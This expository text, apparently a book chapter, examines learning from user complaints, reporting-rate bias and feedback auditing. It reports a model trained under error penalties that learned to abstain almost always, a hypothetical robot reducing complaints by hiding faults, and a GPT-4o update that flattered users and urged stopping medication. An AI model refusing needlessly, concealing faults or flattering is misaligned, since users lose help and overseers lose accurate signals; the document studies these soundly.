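People also complain in words, by writing "no, the other one", repeating a request or telling the chatbot that it has made a mistake. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) built a system that learns from such messages. In their game, a person described three to five abstract shapes, and a model had to pick them out from ten over several turns. Afterwards, the original version of the same model read the conversations and judged from the person's next messages whether each action had satisfied them. The researchers then retrained the model that played the game and repeated the process.

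Over six rounds, the share of games the model won rose from 31% to 82%. The untrained model won only 33% at the end, so the improvement did not come from people getting better at the game. But the most successful version learned only from positive signals, which included people moving on to the next shape. Versions that also used negative signals, such as complaints, did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that a person who rejects one action gives little information about which of the many others is right, and that the negative signals seemed to interfere with learning.

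Feedback is harder to identify in ordinary conversations than in this game. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message in 109 chatbot conversations. In later turns, more than half of the messages contained feedback, most of it negative. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback, it detected only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

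The feedback also reflected the prompts. In one of the two datasets, prompts that led to complaints were less clear than average. Praise could be misleading too, because some users praised the chatbot for going along with harmful requests.

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. The table shows results for one of them, Vicuna-7B, trained on one of the datasets. MT-Bench contains short, expert-written questions, and WildBench contains longer, harder requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers.

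| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage rejected ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Copy a stronger model's answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Copy its answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but the stronger model also sees the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training only on the direction of the feedback had little effect on one test and made the model worse on the other. Adding the content of the complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess what users left unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

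Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback was useful but the automatic judges did not detect this. They took a set of good answers and introduced an error into each, for example by reversing cause and effect. A model then tried to improve each answer with different amounts of help. The table shows how often it fixed the error.

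| What the model was told | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a complaint alone helped, but an explanation of how to fix the problem helped about three times as much. With feedback from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the issues, compared with 70% without that feedback, and the smaller model resolved 53%, compared with 26%.

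Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a strong language model judge which version was better in the real cases where only the version with feedback had resolved the issue. It chose that version in only 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's. Judges tended to miss the errors that models could not fix unaided, and they favoured improvements in style. A developer who relies on such judges may therefore discard the very complaints that contain information the models lack.

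This weakens but does not overturn the negative result of Liu and colleagues, who also used automatic judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the feedback to a model while it revised a single answer, without training the model. In the controlled experiment, a model with access to the exact error wrote the complaints. For the real conversations, human annotators agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether an issue had been resolved.

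They also filtered out about half of the real feedback because it did not apply to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later add that it should be vegan. This filtering is a sensible way to find errors, but it removes many of the complaints that would show how people differ in what they want. The remaining feedback is mostly about mistakes, which nearly everyone would want fixed.

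### The argument that prohibitions are better than preferences

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes a general reason to learn from negative feedback. The title is a Latin phrase for approaching a subject through what it is not. Cheng's argument has four steps:

1. What makes one answer better than another depends on the context and on many qualities that affect one another, such as detail, tone and accuracy. No finite set of comparisons can capture this completely.
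2. Errors are separate and checkable. An answer contradicts itself or it does not, whatever its other qualities.
3. Each prohibition removes some answers and never brings any back, so the set of permitted answers can only shrink.
4. After enough prohibitions, almost any answer that remains is acceptable.

Cheng compares this with Karl Popper's view of science, in which one counterexample can refute a general claim but no number of confirmations can prove it. The argument would also explain why models trained on comparisons learn to flatter users, since agreement is an easy substitute for quality. Cheng presents no new experiments and relies on earlier results, including those of Zhu et al. and Duan et al.

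Those results give the argument too little support. Penalties alone worked for mathematics on some models but failed on others, and Duan and colleagues' method depended on moral instructions. Cheng also cites Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers according to written principles. But that method then trains on comparisons, in which a model chooses the better of two answers.

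The third step doesn't distinguish prohibitions from comparisons. If a person is consistent, each comparison also rules out some weights permanently, as we saw with the feasible region. If people disagree, prohibitions conflict just as comparisons do. In the cup example, someone with w = 0.5 objects to paths B and C, and someone with w = 2 objects to path A. Together they prohibit every path, although B might be a reasonable compromise.

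The fourth step fails because a system can obey many prohibitions by doing nothing useful. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which training penalised errors but let the model abstain. In all three runs, the model's typical probability of attempting an answer fell below 1% within ten training steps, though it was still right about 95% of the time when the researchers made it answer. The anchor to the original model did not get it answering again, because the anchor's pull had almost vanished. This is probably because the usual anchor averages over the model's current behaviour, so an action the model has stopped taking hardly counts.

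A developer could add a rule against unnecessary refusals. But a chatbot can't always tell a dangerous request from a harmless one, so it will sometimes break either this rule or the one against answering dangerous requests. Suppose it receives 100 dangerous requests and 900 harmless ones that look similar, and the developer can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Dangerous requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
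|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 200 |
| Lenient | 20 | 50 |

The strict and lenient settings both answer some dangerous requests and refuse some harmless ones, so each breaks both prohibitions. If answering one dangerous request is as bad as refusing w harmless ones, the strict setting's errors are as bad as 5w + 200 harmless refusals, and the lenient setting's are as bad as 20w + 50. The strict setting is better only if w exceeds 10. Prohibitions alone don't determine whether it does, however many are listed.

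Cheng accepts that prohibitions alone may not fully describe helpfulness, creativity and tone. The paper therefore recommends prohibitions for safety, accuracy and logic, and preferences for the rest. Duan and colleagues' finding that positive examples mainly improved helpfulness fits this division. The division works for rules that a system can follow without sacrificing much else, such as not inventing citations. But deciding whether to refuse a suspicious request involves both safety and helpfulness, so to set w, someone has to weigh a dangerous answer against a number of needless refusals.

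## Measuring who complains and correcting for it

The reporting rate is the share of bad experiences that lead to a complaint. It usually differs between groups, so a system that minimises complaints may serve the people who complain most readily and leave everyone else worse off.

Suppose 1,000 people each use the coffee robot once and have a bad experience if it doesn't take the path they prefer. 900 of them are relaxed about their laptops. They have w = 0.5, prefer path A and complain after 2% of their bad experiences. The other 100 are careful. They have w = 2, prefer path B and complain after 30% of theirs.

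| Path | Who has a bad experience | Complaints | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 careful users | 30 | 300 seconds |
| B | 900 relaxed users | 18 | 1,350 seconds |

A designer who minimises complaints would choose path B, which costs users 4.5 times as much in total. Dividing each group's complaints by its reporting rate repairs the count:

bad experiences = sum over groups of (complaints / reporting rate)

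The 30 complaints about path A then stand for 30 / 0.3 = 100 bad experiences, and the 18 about path B for 18 / 0.02 = 900. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. A designer can fit tradeoff weights the same way, by counting each complaint from a relaxed user 50 times and each one from a careful user 3.3 times. With the simple update rule for corrections, the designer has to scale these numbers down, or a single complaint could change the tradeoff weights as much as a batch of 50 and overshoot.

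The estimated complaint rates need not be exact. The corrected count favours path A as long as the designer's estimate of the careful users' rate is more than 1.7 times the estimate for the relaxed users, and the true ratio is 15. But estimates for quiet groups are noisy. The number of complaints about path B would typically vary by about 4 from one round to the next, which shifts the estimate by about 200 bad experiences. If a group never complains, this correction cannot estimate how many bad experiences it had.

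### Why reporting rates differ

The relaxed users in this example may complain far less than the careful ones because their losses are smaller, even if both groups are equally willing to complain. A relaxed user loses 1.5 seconds on path B, and a careful user loses 3 seconds on path A. If everyone has the same complaint threshold of about 3.5 seconds, and σ is 1, the threshold model predicts reporting rates of 2% and 30%, so doubling the loss makes complaints 15 times as common.

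Predictions for the overcautious path C, on which a relaxed user loses 4 seconds and a careful user loses 1 second, differ greatly under these two explanations. If the reporting rates are fixed habits, path C draws 48 complaints, 30 of them from careful users. If everyone has the same threshold, it draws about 610, nearly all from relaxed users. A designer can therefore try path C to find out which explanation is closer to the truth. Until then, applying a reporting rate measured on one path to another is risky.

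People may also become more or less ready to complain as a system improves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to each supervise 64 trials in which a robot arm put coloured shapes into matching holes. Half supervised a weak robot, which was heading for failure in 75% of trials, and the rest supervised a strong one, which was heading for failure in 25%. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

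According to the paper, people missed 11.3% of needed corrections with the weak robot and 2.8% with the strong one. They made needless corrections in 2.0% of the weak robot's good trials and 9.8% of the strong robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

However, the missed-correction rates don't fit the paper's counts. The people with the weak robot saw 1,440 trials that needed a correction and 480 that did not. At the reported rates they would have made about 1,287 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. The table shows the effect of swapping the two missed-correction rates. It also covers silent trials, in which nobody corrected the robot.

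| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections, as counted in the paper | 1,411 | 539 |
| Corrections implied by the reported rates | 1,287 | 608 |
| Corrections implied after the swap | 1,409 | 567 |
| Share of silent trials that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same share, implied by the reported rates | 26% | 1% |
| The same share, implied after the swap | 7.9% | 4.0% |

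The paper probably swaps the labels "weak" and "strong" for both the missed corrections and the silent trials. If so, people missed more failures with the strong robot. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people to trust a robot that usually succeeds.

The share of failures that people missed was about four times as high with one robot as with the other, whichever way round the labels belong. A designer who measures a reporting rate and then improves the robot should therefore measure the rate again. The table also suggests that silence is weaker evidence of success when a robot fails often, since the weak robot has the higher share of failures among silent trials in both calculations.

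These participants corrected roughly 90% or more of the failures, but they were watching closely and believed their pay depended on it. People who use a system for their own purposes have less reason to report its faults.

### Who complains to the city

New York's 311 service takes non-emergency complaints by phone, app and website. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) studied complaints about heating and hot water in about 140,000 rented buildings. They had no direct record of which buildings were cold, so they trained a program to predict heating violations from features such as a building's age, value and boiler type. They then compared its predictions with the complaints from the winter of 2016–17.

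Of the about 34,000 buildings where the program predicted a violation, 19,317 (57%) had no complaints all season. Tenants complained in another 7,498 buildings where the program predicted no violation. The neighbourhoods of the first group had lower rents and incomes, higher unemployment, more minority residents and more people with limited English than those of the second.

The 57% figure probably overstates how many tenants put up with the cold. The program was right only about 75% of the time, and it predicted violations in 24% of buildings, although inspectors had recorded them in only about 5% during the three years of training data. Many of the silent buildings may therefore have been warm. But if inspectors mostly visit after a complaint, their records leave out cold buildings where nobody complained. The differences between neighbourhoods are better evidence than the total, provided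 that the program's errors don't follow the same pattern.

A system that learns from such complaints can inherit these gaps even if its designers care about fairness. In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained programs to decide which New York building complaints need urgent attention, and rewarded them for treating neighbourhoods equally. But the reward measures equal treatment relative to the number of complaints. Aldridge and colleagues acknowledge that the programs will still neglect neighbourhoods that report little unless someone corrects the complaint numbers first.

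### People who leave instead of complaining

Unhappy people can also leave rather than complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining in the hope of improvement "voice". He observed that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would have been the most effective at complaining.

Suppose the coffee robot always takes path A, and after each round of trips half of the remaining careful users give up on it and fetch their own coffee. Complaints fall from 30 to 15 and then to about 8 even though the robot's path hasn't changed, so the designer may wrongly conclude that the robot is improving. If the designer refits the weights to the remaining users, the estimate of w will drift towards 0.5, and the robot will suit the people who left even less.

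Dividing by the reporting rate doesn't correct for people who stop using the system, because they no longer have experiences to report. A designer needs to record who leaves and ask some of them why. Exit is less informative than a complaint, since people may leave because they changed jobs or gave up coffee. Exit is hardest to detect when people can't leave completely. Tenants with a cold flat may be unable to move, and an office worker may keep using the robot but put the laptop away first.

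### Using repeated reports of the same problem

If several people can see the same problem, the number of repeated reports shows how readily they report it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used this idea to study complaints about street trees in New York. The city doesn't know when a branch fell, and if nobody reports it, the city may never find out. But after the first report, it knows that the branch is there. The researchers therefore count the later reports about the same incident until the city inspects or repairs it, or until a fixed period ends:

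reports per day = number of later reports / number of days counted after the first report

They leave out the first report because every incident in the data has one. Including it would make even the quietest neighbourhood look responsive.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two districts each have 10 reported trees, and the city takes 20 days to deal with each one after the first report. One district sends 40 further reports, or 0.2 per tree per day, and the other sends 10, or 0.05 per tree per day. If reports arrive independently at a constant rate, the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by that rate, which gives 5 days in one district and 20 in the other. We can also calculate how likely residents are to report a problem at all before it disappears:

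P(at least one report) = 1 − exp(−reports per day × days the problem lasts)

For problems that last 20 days, this probability is 98% in the district that reports more and 63% in the other. Ten reported trees in each district would then suggest about 10 problems in the first and about 16 in the second.

Liu and colleagues estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waited an average of 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes. People in Chicago also reported urgent problems faster, but some of the links between reporting speed and demographics differed from New York's, so a designer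 can't simply use another city's reporting rates.

These delays may be underestimates. The statistical model treats about 66% of incidents as ones that would draw no second report during the counting period, whatever the daily rate, but the delay calculation does not account for this. The comparison between boroughs is probably more reliable than the number of days.

The method also requires that people report independently and that records show which reports concern the same incident. If people can see that someone has already complained, they may not bother to complain themselves, and the estimated rate will be too low. Liu and colleagues note that the method is poorly suited to private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Many complaints about tradeoffs are also private. When the robot delivers one person's coffee too slowly, nobody else is likely to report it. The method would work better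 for a robot that blocks a shared corridor, or for a software fault that affects many users in the same way.

### Comparing complaints with inspections

A city can also learn about reporting rates by sending inspectors to places regardless of whether anyone has complained. Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, combined about 9.6 million New York complaints with about 1 million inspection ratings. Their model has two connected parts:

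1. A neural network predicts the true condition of each neighbourhood for each type of problem, such as damaged streets or rats.
2. A reporting model predicts the chance of a complaint from that condition and from facts about the neighbourhood's population, such as income and age.

Where inspection ratings exist, the model can learn how the chance of a complaint varies between neighbourhoods in the same condition. Where they don't, it can estimate condition partly from complaints, adjusting for who lives there. On real data, its predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspection ratings as predictions from complaints alone did. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the correlation for complaints alone was at most about 0.19, which makes them a very poor guide to a neighbourhood's condition.

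When actual conditions were the same, residents complained more in neighbourhoods that were richer, denser, older, whiter or better educated. They also complained more where conditions were worse, which fits the idea that people are more likely to report larger losses.

This method depends on inspections that complaints did not trigger. If inspectors visit only after a complaint, their ratings don't cover places where nobody complained. The city's records don't show why each rat inspection took place, so Balachandar and colleagues kept only those where inspectors had visited many buildings in the same area that week. This probably removed most, but perhaps not all, of the visits that followed complaints. Ratings also covered only 5 of the 139 types of problem. Estimates for the other 134 rely on the assumption that reporting patterns carry over from the types with ratings, which could be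 wrong if, for example, people who readily report potholes are less willing to report their landlord.

A designer can obtain similar evidence for a robot or chatbot by auditing a random sample of cases in which nobody complained.

### Learning from the neighbours

Some problems spread across an area, and then the neighbours' complaints are evidence about a silent district. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, applied this to floods in New York. If every district around a silent one reports flooding, the silent one has probably flooded too. Their model gives the probability of a flood in one district when the state of its neighbours is known:

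P(flood) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (a + b × (flooded neighbours − dry neighbours))))

The number a reflects how common floods are, and b how strongly neighbouring districts resemble each other. Suppose a is −0.5, b is 0.4 and a district has four neighbours. The probability of a flood there is 90% if all four neighbours have flooded and 1.5% if none has. Then suppose residents report 30% of floods and nobody in this district has reported one. The probability falls to 1% if the neighbours are all dry, but only to 86% if they have all flooded, so in that case the city should probably send someone to look.

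The city doesn't know the true state of the neighbours either, so the model estimates all the districts together, along with how reporting rates vary with the population. Agostini and colleagues fitted it to reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm Ida in 2021, then used it to predict which districts would report floods over the following days. Its predictions were more accurate than those of models that did not separate floods from reports. Inspectors sent according to its predictions would also have gone to poorer and less white neighbourhoods more nearly in proportion to their populations.

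The test with real data checked the model against later reports, not a record of actual floods. It can't show how well the model finds floods that nobody ever reports, which matter most here. The researchers tested this in simulations, but they generated the floods and reports according to the model's own assumptions, including that nobody reports a flood that did not happen.

A designer could use the same approach for similar tasks. If most people complain when the robot passes over their laptops, the few who say nothing may dislike it too. But preferences can vary more between neighbouring desks than floodwater does between neighbouring places, so this assumption could hide real differences in w.

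### Testing whether one group is worse off

Sometimes a designer can't estimate reporting rates but can set a limit on how much they differ. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use such a limit to test whether a system harms one group more than others. They compare the group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose the group's number of reports per harmful experience is at most b times the average for all users. Then:

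group's risk of harm / average risk of harm ≥ (share of reports / share of users) / b

If a group makes up 10% of users but sends 17.5% of reports, and b is 1.25, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

This works well for path A in the cup example. The careful users make up 10% of users and send all the complaints, so with b at 1.25 their risk is at least 8 times the average. The true figure is 10. But if the robot takes path C and the reporting rates stay at 2% and 30%, careful users send 30 of the 48 complaints, or 62.5%. The same calculation then implies that they are at least 5 times as likely as the average user to have a bad experience, when in fact every user has one. The calculation fails because the careful users' reporting rate is 6.25 times the average, far above the assumed limit of 1.25.

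The test can also overlook harm to a majority. When the robot takes path B, the relaxed users send all the complaints, but they make up 90% of users. Their share of complaints can therefore be at most 1.11 times their share of users, however badly the robot treats them.

The method lets an administrator repeat the test after every report. Ordinary statistical tests produce too many false alarms if someone keeps checking the results until one looks significant. Dai and colleagues use tests that keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, no matter how often anyone looks or how many groups they compare.

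They tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The tests compared 29 groups by age and sex, with the chance of a false alarm set at 10%. Three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, totals reached between 22 February and 28 March 2021. Later studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. However, the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for, and they had to assume that no group made false reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

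Companies that run chatbots would need a steady supply of organised reports to use such tests. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* for permanent systems that collect reports about a particular AI product and look for patterns in them. Their example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that led the chatbot to validate conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But social media posts mainly reveal problems that are widespread and entertaining enough to share. If a chatbot were too cautious about one rare illness, few people would notice and their posts would probably not spread.

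### What a few ratings reveal about a chatbot

In the cup example, reporting rates differed between groups. With chatbot ratings, they also depend on whether the user liked the answer, since unhappy users are more likely to respond. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random" because the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself.

Suppose people use a chatbot 100 times and leave 3 thumbs-down and 1 thumbs-up. If quality is the share of answers that satisfy the user, then:

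thumbs-up per use = quality × reporting rate of satisfied users

thumbs-down per use = (1 − quality) × reporting rate of dissatisfied users

There are two equations and three unknowns, so quality is not identifiable from ratings alone. Two very different chatbots fit these ratings equally well.

| Quality | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 of 90, or 1.1% | 3 of 10, or 30% |
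| 50% | 1 of 50, or 2% | 3 of 50, or 6% |

The designer needs outside knowledge of κ, the number of times more readily dissatisfied users respond than satisfied ones. Dividing one equation by the other then gives the quality:

quality = κ / (κ + thumbs-down / thumbs-up)

With three thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, a κ of 27 implies a quality of 90%, and a κ of 3 implies 50%.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much such knowledge helps. They took answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, and kept only the answers that their program could sort into 18 topics. They then simulated users who rated only some answers, at rates that varied by topic and by whether the user was satisfied. Because they knew every score, they could check each estimate against the true share of satisfactory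 answers, 62.5%.

The table shows the error of three methods in percentage points. One uses the share of thumbs-up without correction. Another divides by the overall response rate for each topic. The last also uses a prior, a rough initial belief about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users report.

| Largest κ in the simulation | Raw ratings | Divided by each topic's response rate | With a prior on reporting rates |
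|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The paper's abstract gives the error of raw ratings as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results start at 2.5 points. The prior made the estimate worse where satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, but it helped a great deal in the other three rows. Dividing by each topic's response rate helped much less, because it treated satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic alike. Any correction that uses the wrong groups would have the same problem.

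The prior was centered on a response rate of about 7% for satisfied users and a κ of about 2.5, with a wide margin around both numbers. The simulated satisfied users had reporting rates between 2% and 12%, which average exactly 7%, so the experiment shows how well the method works when the prior is roughly right. It doesn't show how easily a company could find the right prior.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that a company can get the necessary numbers from its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down records. To convert these into reporting rates, they suggest assuming that about half the answers are good. With 3 thumbs-down and 1 thumbs-up, this gives a κ of 3, and the formula then returns the assumed quality of 50%. If we had assumed a quality of 90%, κ would have been 27 and the formula would have returned 90%.

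They reply that the resulting prior is wide enough to allow for errors in the assumed quality, and they cite surveys of other products that put κ between 1.5 and 6. For our 100 uses, this range implies a quality between 33% and 67%, which is still too wide to tell a mediocre chatbot from a fairly good one. A set of answers whose quality someone has checked independently would be a better source for κ, and the paper recommends such a set for testing the estimate.

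### From corrected ratings to tradeoff weights

To learn a tradeoff, a designer needs to compare different kinds of error, and people may also be more likely to report some kinds than others. A user notices a needless refusal immediately, but someone who receives harmful medical advice may believe it and so have no reason to complain.

Suppose users report 10% of needless refusals and 1% of harmful answers. If a developer receives 20 complaints about refusals and 5 about harmful answers, dividing by the reporting rates gives an estimated 200 refusals and 500 harmful answers. A developer who relied on the raw counts would make the chatbot less cautious when it may already be too lenient. The correction accounts for how often users report each kind of error, but it doesn't show how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

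A developer can sometimes compare two versions of a chatbot without knowing the exact reporting rates. If similar people use both versions, and one gets half as many complaints about needless refusals as the other, it has probably made half as many needless refusals. The unknown reporting rate cancels out as long as it is the same for both versions. But it doesn't cancel when the developer compares refusals with harmful answers, or compares versions that bother different people, as paths A and B do.

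### Should a stronger grievance count for more?

Correcting for reporting rates shows how many people had a bad experience, but a designer still has to decide how to weigh one person's experience against another's. Suppose the robot now has 600 relaxed users and 400 careful ones. Path A is worse for the careful users, who lose 3 seconds each, or 1,200 seconds in total. Path B is worse for the relaxed users, who lose 1.5 seconds each, or 900 seconds in total. Path A is better if the designer wants fewer people to lose time, but path B is better if the designer wants to minimize the total time lost.

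One argument for adding up losses is that a count ignores how much is at stake for each person, so a majority that hardly cares could always overrule a minority that cares a great deal. Some people would go further and argue that a serious grievance should take priority over any number of small ones. On that view, even the original 1,000 users should get path B, because nobody loses more than 1.5 seconds on it, while some lose 3 seconds on path A. Path B was the worse choice in the opening example only if small losses to many people can add up to more than larger losses to a few.

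The case for counting everyone equally is that strength of feeling is hard to compare and easy to exaggerate. If stronger complaints carry more weight, people have a reason to exaggerate. People used to poor service may also complain only mildly about a large loss. Even losses measured in seconds of delay aren't fully comparable, since a second may matter more to someone late for a meeting than to someone on a break.

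Neither argument justifies using the raw number of complaints. In the threshold example, a loss twice as large led to 15 times as many complaints, so a designer who measures strength of feeling by the number of complaints gives the careful users far more weight than their losses justify. It is better to estimate each group's weights and size first, then decide openly how to combine them. Sometimes the decision makes no difference. With 900 relaxed users and 100 careful ones, path A is better whether we count people or add up their losses.

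## Testing the learned weights and deciding when to ask for comparisons

Weights can fit every recorded complaint and still be wrong, because different combinations of weight and threshold produce the same complaints. Three tests catch most of these errors: predicting new people's complaints, acting on the weights in new settings, and auditing cases where nobody complained.

### Predicting the complaints of new people

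Before fitting the weights, the designer sets aside some people along with all their trips. If the designer set aside random trips instead, the same people would appear in both the fitting and test data, and a model could do well just by recording that Ana complains a lot. The fitted model then predicts the chance of a complaint on each trip that was set aside. A common score is the average of −log P(what happened). If the model puts the chance of a complaint at 93%, a complaint adds 0.07 to the score and silence adds 2.7, so confident mistakes count heavily. The model should at least beat a constant guess at the overall complaint rate.

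The pattern of errors often shows which assumption is wrong. In the table, the model assumes that w is 2, c is 1.5, σ is 1 and people watch every trip. The first row gives the complaint rates it predicts, and each other row gives the real rates if one of these assumptions is wrong for the new people.

| What is true of the new people | Complaints about A | Complaints about C | Complaints about D |
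|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions are right | 93% | 31% | 93% |
| w is 2.5 | 99.9% | 16% | 84% |
| c is 3 | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| σ is 2 | 77% | 40% | 77% |
| They watch only half the trips | 47% | 15% | 47% |

If the estimate of w is too low, people complain more than predicted about the risky path A and less about the cautious paths C and D. A higher threshold and inattention both reduce complaints everywhere, but complaints about path C can distinguish them, because a higher threshold almost eliminates complaints about small losses, while inattention removes the same share of all complaints. If the predictions fail for only one group, the weights probably reflect the other groups. Frequent complaints that no set of weights can explain suggest a missing feature.

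The new people must also see varied paths, since complaints about path A alone can't tell Ana from Ben.

### Acting on the weights in new settings

In the second test, the system uses the weights to choose its behaviour in a setting that wasn't used to fit them. At the desk, for example, the robot must either spend 4 seconds over the laptop or make a 9-second detour. If the estimate of w is 2 but the person's real w is 2.5, the robot skips the detour, which is worse for the person by the equivalent of 1 second. The designer can't measure this loss with the learned weights, because the path the robot chose always scores best under them. Instead, the designer can show people the chosen path and an alternative, without saying which the robot chose, and ask which they prefer.

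Measuring how closely a learned reward matches the true one cannot replace this test. Metz and colleagues trained reward models on six types of simulated feedback in ten environments: six with simulated bodies that run, hop or swim, three with driving, and one with a robot arm. They then trained a new system on each learned reward. A simulated humanoid performed almost as well as an expert, even though its learned reward correlated comparatively weakly with the true one. A four-legged robot performed poorly with a strongly correlated reward, which can happen when a reward is accurate for most behaviour but wrong about the few choices that decide performance.

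Training can also push a system towards behaviour that the learned reward overrates. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that its developers trained with reward models based on people's preferences. The reward model scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on conversations from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When the developers randomly assigned users to one of the two versions, active users engaged 2.9% less with the new one. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on the two sets of conversations, as a warning. Their final measure was engagement, which doesn't show whether people were better off.

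If a system passes the first test but fails the second, the cause is usually either that two features always changed together in the old settings, like the laptop and the notebook on top of it, or that the system has found behaviour unlike anything people reacted to.

### Auditing the silent cases

The first two tests can miss bad behaviour that nobody reports. The designer therefore draws a random sample of cases without a complaint and has someone judge each one. Suppose 10 of 200 silent trips turn out to be bad. The best estimate of the rate is 5%, but another sample would probably give a slightly different number. A standard 95% range contains every true rate r for which a count of 10 would be unsurprising:

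|10 − 200r| ≤ 1.96 × √(200 × r × (1 − r))

The square root is how much the count typically varies from one sample to the next. If r were 3%, we would expect 6 bad trips, and 10 is within the limit. If r were 9%, we would expect 18, and 10 is almost exactly at the limit. Solving for r gives a range from 2.7% to 9.0%, or about 3% to 9%.

Among 10,000 silent trips, between 270 and 900 would then be bad. If the designer also received 100 justified complaints, people reported between 10% and 27% of their bad trips. The designer can use this reporting rate, estimated from the audit, to correct the complaint counts.

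Before looking at the results, the designer should set a limit on the share of silent trips that can be bad. This audit passes if the limit is 10% and fails if it is 2%. If the limit is 5%, the sample is too small to tell. With 40 bad trips in 800, the range would narrow to between 3.7% and 6.7%. Even a sample of 200 with no bad trips rules out only rates above about 1.5%.

The designer should also sample quiet groups separately. If one trip in ten involves a careful user, a sample of 200 trips contains only about 20 of them, too few to detect a moderate problem.

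The best judge of a tradeoff is usually the person affected. It helps to ask whether they would have preferred a particular alternative, since many people will call a trip "fine" if the loss was below their threshold. But they can't judge what they didn't see, so someone also has to check the system's records. A language model can help sort cases, but it shouldn't be the only judge, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language models used as judges often overlook the problems that users point out.

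### Fewer complaints without better behaviour

The audit matters most when complaints are falling. In the threshold model, the probability of a complaint depends on the loss people perceive, their threshold and whether they are watching. A system can reduce complaints by changing any of these, or by losing the people who complain. Suppose 100 people use the coffee robot once a week, all with w = 2, c = 1.5 and σ = 1.

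| What happens | Complaints per week | Loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes path A in full view | 93 | 3 seconds |
| It switches to path B | About 1 | None |
| It takes A but hides half its time over the laptop | About 1 | 3 seconds |
| It takes A, and charming apologies raise the threshold to 4 | 16 | 3 seconds |
| It takes A, but people see only one trip in ten | 9 | 3 seconds |
| It takes A, and half the people stop using it | 47 | 3 seconds for those who stay |

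A robot can reduce complaints as much by hiding a fault as by correcting it. Training that penalises each complaint favours whichever change reduces complaints most easily. Hiding a fault may be easier than fixing it, so the robot could learn to hide faults even if no designer intended it.

A falling complaint rate is good evidence only if the rate of bad cases that nobody complains about is also falling, the critics are still using the system, and people can see as much of its behaviour as before.

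### What happened when chatbots learned from ratings

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. If so, the tradeoff weights between the reward signals were wrong.

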